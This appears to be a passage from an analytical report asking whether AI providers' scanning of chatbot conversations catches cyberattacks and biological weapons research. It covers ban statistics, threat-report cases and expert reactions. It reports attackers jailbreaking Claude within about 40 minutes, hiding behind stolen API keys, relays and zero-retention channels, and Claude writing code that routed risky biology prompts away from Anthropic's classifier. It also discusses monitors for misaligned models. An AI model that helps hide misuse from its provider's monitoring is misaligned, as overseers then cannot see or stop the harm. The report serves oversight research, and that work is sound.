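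A ban can cut someone off from a tool they need for work. If catching one dangerous user justifies a thousand wrongful bans, precision has to exceed about 0.1%. The first flag alone is well below that, but two independent checks are precise enough. A report to the police can send officers to an innocent person's door and take them away from other cases. If a correct report justifies only ten wrongful ones, precision has to exceed about 9%, and two checks on the text are far below that.

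The ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, particularly for biological weapons, where B could be enormous. The benefit also depends on the response, because a refused user can try another chatbot and an arrested one can't. Even so, a false positive rate that is tolerable for refusals can be indefensible for bans, so whether a classifier is accurate enough depends on what it is used for.

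Staff time sets another limit. If each flag takes five minutes to review, a million flags a day would occupy about 10,400 full-time reviewers, and 10,000 flags would occupy about 100. A provider could save a great deal of work by reviewing only the flags with the highest scores, where precision should be well above the average, but then nobody would read the dangerous conversations with middling scores.

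### What the providers count

Real enforcement figures ought to show how often such systems go wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest totals from the company's transparency hub, and earlier editions allow a comparison over two years:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
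| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, to about 63,000 a day, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The totals are consistent with the company making mistakes more often as it banned more people, becoming more willing to admit them, or banning a different kind of account.

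Assuming that the reversals were correct, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million Anthropic bans in the last row were mistakes, or 0.4%. The true number could be much higher, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Of those, 11% won, and if 11% of all the bans were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million people in six months. Neither percentage is a sound estimate of the error rate, because the users who appeal may not be typical. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in to the banned account and fill in a form, which someone running many disposable accounts is unlikely to do. An innocent user may not bother either if it is easy to switch to another chatbot.

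The totals cover every kind of violation, so a reader could not pick out the 832 accounts that Anthropic has reported banning for cyber misuse. The early rows also may not be strictly comparable with the later ones. Anthropic described the bans in its late 2024 figures as enforcement of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude, while the 2026 page also lists breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries.

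OpenAI publishes less, and its *Trust & transparency* page has no total for bans or appeals. For January to June 2026, the page lists 620 government requests for user data without the content of conversations, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. These figures don't include cases that OpenAI reported to the authorities on its own initiative.

European law requires more detail, but the resulting suspension figures overstate how many people were locked out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings to users as "suspension" of the service, and that it can count several actions against one piece of content.

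Both companies disclose more about child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic made 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matches with the digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that detects uncatalogued images. Fingerprint matching avoids most of the base-rate problem because a harmless photograph very rarely matches a known image. No similar method exists for conversations about pathogens or networks, but the breakdown shows that Anthropic can publish its reports by detection method.

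### What the totals leave out

When Anthropic opened its transparency hub, it called its first set of statistics a starting point. The set consisted of bans, appeals, overturned bans, child-safety reports and government requests, and the July 2026 page still has the same five. To judge bulk scanning for weapons, hacking or covert influence, one would need figures that neither this page nor OpenAI's provides:

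- the precision of the flags for each kind of harm, with the number of flags and how many of them a person reviewed;
- an estimate of missed cases, for example from a random sample of unflagged conversations or from cases that outsiders found first;
- the share of bans that began with an automated flag, rather than a tip, a user's report or an investigator's search;
- the number of bans for each kind of harm, separate from bans for location and other breaches of the terms;
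- how long an account had been active in the misuse before the ban, and how often the company went to the police.

The share of bans that began with an automated flag matters most for comparing bulk scanning with targeted methods. OpenAI told European regulators that in 2024 its human investigators ran targeted searches for particular harms, such as fraud, alongside its automated detection. A total would not separate the bans from these two sources, so the share can't be guessed from it.

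Missed cases are the hardest to estimate. In the example, five of the about 999 million conversations that go unflagged each day are dangerous, so even a random sample of a million would probably contain none. A provider can estimate missed cases better by planting test conversations, or by checking whether its classifiers had flagged accounts that it later learned about from someone else. Microsoft says it tracks recall, as well as precision and error rates, for the filters on its Bing search engine, with human reviewers overseeing the measurements.

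Both companies publish completed versions of the EU's standard reporting spreadsheets, which include a table on the accuracy of automated moderation and so may contain some error rates. The covering documents give none. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) limits its data to the parts of Claude.ai that the law covers, so any error rates in its spreadsheet could not describe Anthropic's scanning as a whole.

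Outsiders also can't tell from ban totals whether a detector has stopped working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its own models, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The company then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

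### An outside look at a provider's monitoring

In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one part of that assessment. That part covers misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, rather than users who misuse models. It is still relevant because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on automated monitors that go through records of what its models did inside the company. The same arithmetic applies to those monitors, because they also look for rare events in a very large amount of text.

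According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology of the company's report but agreed that the risk was low. A low risk doesn't show that the monitors work well, because the risk also depends on what the models are able and inclined to do.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or blacked out passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

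Preparing records for an outsider can itself uncover missed cases. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, from sessions that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while assembling material to share with METR.

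## Has scanning caught cyberattacks?

AI companies have caught hackers who used their chatbots in serious attacks, including espionage by government-backed groups. In the best-documented cases, the hackers had broken into networks and taken data before the company banned them. The companies rarely say how they first noticed the hackers, so it is seldom clear whether bulk scanning helped catch them.

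### What the case reports document

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the largest collection of cases, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a typical sample. It labels each group with a code beginning with GTG.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a long-running hacking group that targets governments and diplomats. GTG-20006 used Claude to automate much of its work, including rewriting its malware whenever security software detected it. GTG-50014 is a loose group of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates, who had Claude search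 around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. GTG-50029 is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which a criminal it calls GTG-2002 used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data from hospitals, emergency services and government bodies and then demand a ransom. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes another earlier case, involving GTG-1002, a group that the company believes works for the Chinese state. The group had Claude do 80–90% of the hands-on hacking, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

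| Operation | Trigger | Duration before the ban | Harm before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | Not stated | Not stated | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail records taken from at least eight; over 300,000 national identity records stolen |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | Not stated | Not stated overall; about three weeks on one stolen key | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider; data on about 200 organisations taken through another company |
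| Student exploit group (GTG-10007) | Not stated | Not stated | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records stolen |
| Activist (GTG-50029) | Not stated | About a month on stolen keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; records of party donors and members stolen |
| Data extortion (GTG-2002) | Threat hunting | Not stated; at least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month | Medical, financial and personal data stolen; ransom demands sometimes above $500,000 |
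| Chinese espionage (GTG-1002) | "Sustained nature of the attack" | Not stated | About 30 organisations targeted; a handful breached |

Anthropic describes the harm in all six cases but the trigger in only two. Its count of targets in the Russian campaign includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or early scouting, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations.

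### What set off the investigations

In threat hunting, investigators look for signs of an attack without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic briefly mentions that it used "ad hoc threat hunting" to find a group of Chinese hackers who had used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months and had apparently broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. It had found "the first case", which appears to be the extortionist, the same way.

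After catching the extortionist, Anthropic began developing a classifier to help its standard enforcement detect similar activity, which suggests that the standard system had missed this case. Anthropic doesn't explain whether its hunt began with a lead about one group or with a search through everyone's stored conversations. The case therefore supports keeping records and employing investigators more clearly than it supports scanning every message.

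What triggered detection in the Chinese espionage case is just as hard to classify. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, which is one argument for analysing many sessions together. According to Anthropic, this deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several per second. An automated system could have noticed that rate without reading the messages, or it could have added up many mildly suspicious messages. The case is evidence for scanning what people write only if the system did the latter.

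It is clearer how some smaller cases were detected. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, an automated tool that analyses conversations in bulk. This is the clearest success for bulk scanning in the company's cyber reports, but it may have come too late to stop the malware from being used. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

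In another case, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four accounts that North Korean hackers had just opened, and the hackers abandoned the other two. The hackers had not yet typed a prompt, so there was no conversation to scan. Anthropic instead used information about known attackers. The hackers were using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. The campaign continued without those accounts and went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

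We know little about whether banned hackers return. Anthropic added monitoring to catch further activity by the student group and the ShinyHunters affiliates, but doesn't report whether any of them came back.

It is easier to see how a targeted method might have found the Russian group. Microsoft (2026) had been watching one part of the group's operation, an attack on guests using hotel Wi-Fi, since early May, and the security firm ReliaQuest reported some of the same activity on July 23. Anthropic cites Microsoft's report but doesn't say when it discovered the group itself, so either Anthropic or Microsoft could have noticed it first. CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* says that Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations to as early as February, so if the AI was Claude, the group may have used it for months.

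### Stolen keys as cover

An API key is a secret code that lets software send requests to a model through a customer's account. A hacker who steals one can use the model at the customer's expense. Anthropic points out that this also helps hide the hacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

This happened in several of the September cases. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other companies, including a French retail chain. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, took an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did. In all these cases the keys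 came from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic's systems.

ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that in July 2024 Microsoft discovered people using stolen keys, collected from public websites, to access its OpenAI service.

When a hacker uses a stolen key, almost every clue about the account is misleading, because the location, payment record and history on file belong to the victim. A key could be more valuable to steal if its owner has already passed identity checks for security researchers. A reviewer who opens the account finds the hacker's requests mixed with months of ordinary business, and banning the account cuts off an innocent company. If the owner has zero data retention, there will normally be no stored prompts to review.

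Hackers can also hide their activity by spreading it across many accounts. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group that used relay software to pool accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such tools can hide an individual user's pattern of activity from safety monitoring. Google suggests that providers look for the relays' network traces, which they could do without reading the messages.

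Still, stolen keys are one of the better arguments for scanning content. A request to break into a network reads much the same whoever owns the account, so a classifier can catch it when checks on the account holder would find nothing wrong. A provider might also notice that a shop's customer-service software has started probing other companies' servers. Both approaches work less well if the key belongs to a security company, whose normal work looks like an attack.

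### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Individual cases reveal little about ordinary misuse, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

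Most of the hackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds (560) developed malware, and 65% tried to make malicious files or code harder to recognise. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers in a network they had already entered. Four in five had misused Claude Code.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They didn't multiply the components because the score would then be zero whenever one was missing. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim can therefore still receive a substantial score. The score ranks cases by how concerning they are and doesn't estimate whether an attack would succeed.

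The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are using AI for riskier work. They also report more activity that implies the hacker is already inside a network, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The scores are based partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the scores even if hackers behaved as before.

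The way the researchers chose the accounts makes the trend harder to interpret. They included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily or whom investigators had studied closely. A hacker who asked for only one useful thing would be less likely to appear.

The study's main weakness as evidence on whether scanning works is that it doesn't report how many accounts each detection method found. It credits "a combination of automated safeguards and investigations" by Anthropic's threat intelligence team, so automated flags could have led to 800 of the bans or to 80.

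### Attacks that outsiders found first

The most serious attack that scanning is known to have missed was on nine Mexican government agencies. One or more hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to break into them between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reports that researchers at the Israeli company Gambit Security discovered the attack while searching online for evidence of recent hacking. They found material the attackers had left exposed, including long conversations with Claude.

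This gave outsiders an unusually complete record of the attack. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Live Science reports that Gambit found Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The stolen data included tax records on 195 million identities.

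Early on, when the attacker asked Claude to delete logs, it replied that "specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags". The attacker got past its safeguards in about 40 minutes, and the campaign went on for about seven weeks, though Claude continued to refuse some requests. A monitoring system could have used those refusals as a warning, and Anthropic's newer self-assessment method has Claude report whether it refused.

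Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply, and it thanked Gambit for getting in touch. OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether it noticed anything before Gambit did. Its claim that its tools refused is also hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that an OpenAI model turned the stolen data into 2,597 reports, unless the model refused some requests and accepted others that looked like ordinary data analysis.

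Some of the victims dispute the extent of the damage. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. Gambit also had a commercial interest in publicizing its research, which it published on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But both AI companies banned accounts that the hacker had used, so there is little doubt that the misuse happened.

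Researchers found another operation, Bissa Scanner, through a server its operator had left exposed. The operation had been running since September 2025 and had compromised more than 900 systems by the time they published their findings in April 2026. According to Check Point Research, the operator used Claude mainly to understand and repair the scanning software and to sort the results. There was no sign of a jailbreak. Much of this would look like ordinary software maintenance to a classifier.

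Security firms have found other cases without access to the chats. Amazon's researchers reported that a small group had used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices. The security firm ESET was the first to identify PromptSpy, Android malware that sends requests to Gemini to help it operate a victim's phone. Published accounts don't credit the police with finding any of these cases.

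### How Google and Microsoft find misuse

Google can watch attackers inside and outside its chatbot. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes one group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account credentials. Soon afterwards, Google saw the group send deceptive emails to all the accounts it had researched. Looking up an email address is harmless by itself, but the later attack made the purpose of the searches clear.

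Google reports that the government-backed groups in that edition triggered Gemini's safety responses, and that it took broader action based on their "operational security failures", meaning mistakes that exposed them. It does not say how much each helped it catch the groups. One Chinese group used Gemini several days a week to help with its hacking. Gemini refused its attempts to build things that broke Google's rules, but the group kept using Gemini for other work until Google disabled its assets.

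Automated checks had less evidence of misuse to detect when Google discovered Honestcue, malware that uses Gemini to write pieces of computer code. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that anyone who didn't know the prompt came from malware would be unlikely to consider it malicious. Google learned the prompt's purpose by examining the malware.

Google's strongest claim to have prevented harm also rests on evidence from outside its chatbot. In May, it reported that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. They planned to attack many targets at once, and Google believes it may have stopped them by finding the exploit first and working with the tool's maker. Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included a severity score the model had apparently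 made up.

Microsoft gives less detail. It describes its approach as a combination of "technical protections, intelligence‑driven detections, and coordinated disruption efforts". The intelligence-driven detections probably include searches that start from what Microsoft knows about particular groups. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported no particularly novel attacks using AI. In March 2026, *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described early experiments with AI agents, which Microsoft had not yet seen at scale. The September cases have since made that assessment out of date.

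### Can anyone check the reports?

Many security analysts criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". A specialist who writes as djnn objected that hardly any of it could be verified.

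Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence. Meta was publishing such models, so LeCun had an interest in the argument too. The complaint about missing evidence is much stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one published a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, which also described suspected Chinese hackers using AI but included indicators.

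Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* offers the best reply. It accepts that the reports are partly marketing, meant to persuade customers that the company detects and stops abuse. But only the company that runs a model can see how attackers use it, so defenders who dismiss all its reports lose that information.

Later evidence has also made the November report more believable. The record that Gambit recovered in Mexico shows a criminal using Claude in a similar way, and it came from the attacker's servers, not from Anthropic. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases, and Microsoft independently documented the hotel attacks. These sources support the claim that hackers use Claude to run large operations. They can't confirm how Anthropic found those operations, since a list of the attacker's addresses would look the same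 whether the investigation began with a classifier or a phone call.

### Did scanning reveal hidden attacks, or arrive too late?

Providers seem to have exposed operations that nobody else had noticed. Check Point Research states that only Anthropic's monitoring detected the Chinese espionage campaign. It also found that every operation in its spring review came to light through the attackers' mistakes or a provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. An attacker who makes no mistakes might therefore remain hidden if the provider weren't monitoring.

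But in all six cases in the table, the provider acted after hackers had entered at least one victim's systems. AI has also shortened the time available to stop an attack. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review the next morning would have been too late. Only a system that interrupts the model during the attack could have prevented that breach.

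Threat reports probably make scanning look slower than it is, because a hacker who gives up after a refusal leaves little to write about. In most published cases, real-time blocking had already failed. The reports therefore don't show how many attacks the classifiers prevented, and a provider that wants credit for preventing attacks would need to supply other evidence.

Discovering an attack late can still limit the harm. Anthropic notified organisations affected by the Chinese campaign, which gave them a chance to remove the intruders, and banning attackers may protect later targets. On present evidence, providers' monitoring and investigations have exposed attackers and probably limited some later damage, but they have rarely prevented the first theft. It is unclear how much of this required bulk scanning, because investigators could have achieved some of it using stored logs.

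### "No malicious activity found" on the strongest models

All the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. These safeguards may plausibly have driven hackers to other models, but the absence of known cases is weak evidence that they did.

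Suppose that n hacking operations used the strongest models, and that Anthropic had a probability d of detecting each one by the time it wrote the report. If the detections are independent, the chance that it would find none is

(1 − d)^n

If there were five operations and Anthropic had a 20% chance of detecting each, it would find nothing about a third of the time. With a 50% chance, it would find nothing only 3% of the time, so an empty result would be much more informative. These numbers are invented, but they show why an empty result means little without an estimate of d.

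d could be low for several reasons. The hackers in Vietnam used Claude for nine months, but Fable 5 had been in use for only a few months when the report's period ended in August 2026. Hackers who can get past the safeguards of a stronger model may also be better at avoiding detection, so the rate for ordinary hackers could be too optimistic for them. One trick that fools the monitoring could also hide several operations, so their detections might not be independent.

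However, Anthropic did find one case of illicit distillation involving its strongest models. In illicit distillation, outsiders collect a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's monitoring of its strongest models can therefore detect at least some abuse. But a careful break-in may take only a few hundred requests, far fewer than distillation usually takes, so it may be harder to detect. Anthropic could test its monitoring more directly by having security professionals run realistic attacks on practice networks through ordinary-looking accounts, without warning its investigators. It could then publish how many attacks the investigators caught and how long it took.

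## Has scanning caught biological misuse?

Scanning has helped catch scientists who were using a chatbot for research that could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has shown that any of them wanted to make one. The best evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes five biology cases alongside the hacking operations. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. In all five cases, the users got around controls meant to block access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic credits a classifier with starting only one of the investigations.

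### One blocked request and what lay behind it

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Gain-of-function research means genetically altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property. This can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute.

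The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic's investigators continued because the combination of the subject and the institute worried them. They found that such a request would normally have come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional blocks and used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide the content.

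For their own work, the platform's developers used Claude through grey-market resellers and fake accounts outside the ZDR channel, which is presumably why Anthropic learned so much about them. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, so they built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't name that model or say whether it answered the requests.

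If the application had arrived under ZDR, the classifier could still have blocked it, but investigators would normally have had no text to read afterwards. Anthropic said the request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests that this one arrived some other way and was therefore discovered partly by luck.

At the end of the investigation, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through ZDR partners.

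The developers also made the same alert less likely to recur. They changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote a test to run before releasing the new version. The test sent the platform prompts that Claude normally rejects, and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. As a result, the requests that Anthropic would most want to see were going to other models, where its classifier couldn't flag them.

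Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic cites this case as evidence that its classifiers "robustly guard" the content they are designed to restrict. The classifiers blocked the application, but they later let through some help with the same research. However, editing is probably much less useful to a virologist than advice on experiments.

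This is still the best published evidence that bulk scanning can find biological misuse. A program that checks everyone's messages flagged one request, apparently with no earlier suspicion of the sender, and investigators traced it to a platform with dozens of users. They might have found the platform from its network traffic alone, but they would hardly have learned about the virus or the military institute that way. The ban achieved much less. It delayed the operator by a few days and may have pushed some of the riskiest requests towards companies with weaker safeguards.

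### Bird flu, poxviruses and toxins

Anthropic gives less detail about how it found the other four cases and what happened afterwards:

| Research | Trigger | What the classifier did | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Classifier block | Blocked the grant application; some later editing got through | Operator back within days |
| Bird flu | Not stated | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Not stated |
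| Orthopoxviruses | Not stated | Let the grant application through | Not stated |
| Venoms | Not stated | Let most of the work through, by design | Not stated |
| Toxin redesign | Not stated | Let most of the work through, by design | Not stated |

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. The plan was at a very early stage, but Anthropic judged that the work could produce a virus more capable of causing a pandemic. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says this is because its classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models. It describes the help as mainly "clerical", but it counts study design as clerical work.

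If that explanation is right, the classifiers limited the harm before anyone identified the researcher. The researcher might have preferred a stronger model but had to use one that can't do expert-level biology, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of banned accounts. But the researcher still discussed a potential pandemic virus with Claude for weeks. The protection also depends on the least guarded models remaining bad at biology.

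Orthopoxviruses include smallpox and mpox. In the orthopoxvirus case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifier did not block it because the research focused on weakening the virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system, and the two kinds of research are easy to confuse. Gounder describes the proposal as a plan to help the viruses "better dodge immune defenses", which is nearly the opposite of its stated aim.

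The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account had a randomly generated email address, and its operators logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic could have noticed either sign without reading any messages, but it doesn't say what first drew its attention.

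According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would require weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system, so it focuses on prolonged patterns of use. The bird flu researcher would fit such a pattern, but a reseller's customer might not, because one account mixes questions from a dozen strangers.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a partial solution for business customers. A customer can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI block an individual over suspicious biology or chemistry without cutting off the customer's other users. This depends on the customer's cooperation. A reseller that exists to get around the rules could give a blocked user a new identifier.

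### Why the toxin research got through

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from venomous animals, and then to build software to optimise them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also included molecules that can cause paralysis. The other researcher used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research programme and to help write quarterly progress reports. This researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

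Most of this work passed the classifier, and Anthropic says "this was by design". It built the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were working scientists studying new compounds.

Anthropic argues that widening the policy would not solve the problem, because a provider can't reliably identify what a user intends in highly technical dual-use research, so "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Botulinum toxin, for example, is used to treat migraine, but several countries have also pursued it as a weapon. A better classifier might detect conversations about the toxin more reliably, but it still wouldn't reveal what the user planned to do with it.

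Skilled users also know that providers monitor conversations, so they can prepare an innocent explanation. Some users may not know the real purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them.

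Anthropic's conclusion is a little too absolute, because a classifier can prevent some harm while allowing some benefit. But stricter blocking can also block legitimate work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a doctoral student in immunology complains that they can't use the company's model for trivial background work. The student tried to register for access but says this didn't help an individual researcher. Anthropic also favours giving the strongest biological capabilities only to users it has checked.

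Anthropic eventually banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to decide whether their research was dangerous. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule, and the classifier would probably have let most of the work through too.

### A search that began with institutions

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with "notable dual-use potential". It doesn't say how many had this potential. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which is not what Anthropic found.

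This was a targeted search, in which the investigators started with a particular group of institutions and used stored data to review what people connected with them had done. Targeting makes the base-rate problem much smaller. Even if only one of the 35 efforts was dangerous, an investigator would have to examine only 34 harmless ones to find it, compared with about 10,500 harmless conversations in the earlier example of bulk scanning. The comparison is rough, because a single research effort can include thousands of messages.

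The search could find only people whom Anthropic could connect with one of these institutions, so it would have missed a lone attacker or a scientist who had hidden the connection well. It would also normally have missed the content of anything sent under ZDR. Anthropic usually keeps business customers' prompts for at most 30 days, so the investigators may not have been able to look back much further.

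### Was any of it weapons research?

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain governments routinely evade its controls, not as evidence that an attack using Claude is imminent.

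Two outside experts who reviewed the findings before publication went further, according to Volz's Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the findings as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

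Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious. He told Gounder that it isn't possible to determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. Studying these pathogens isn't suspicious in itself, because they all occur naturally and already threaten public health. A military connection isn't either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that could affect its troops. To judge the research, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institution, and whether the country had an active weapons programme. Much of this is unlikely to appear in a chat.

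Koblentz's caution fits the published evidence better than Weber's description does. The main sign of secrecy is that the scientists hid their locations, but anyone in a blocked country, including a vaccine researcher, has to do that to use Claude. Another biosecurity expert told Gounder anonymously that the scientists could be legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their colleagues in the US and Europe. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, because hiding a toxin's identity doesn't help get around a regional block. But a researcher might hide it to protect an unpublished discovery, or because the funder demanded secrecy.

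Some coverage left out these distinctions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic never claimed.

Other experts were more concerned about who makes these decisions. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for detecting the attempts and making them public, but noted that it did both voluntarily. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the computer scientist John Thickstun said it was uncomfortable that AI companies make such judgements for society without democratic oversight.

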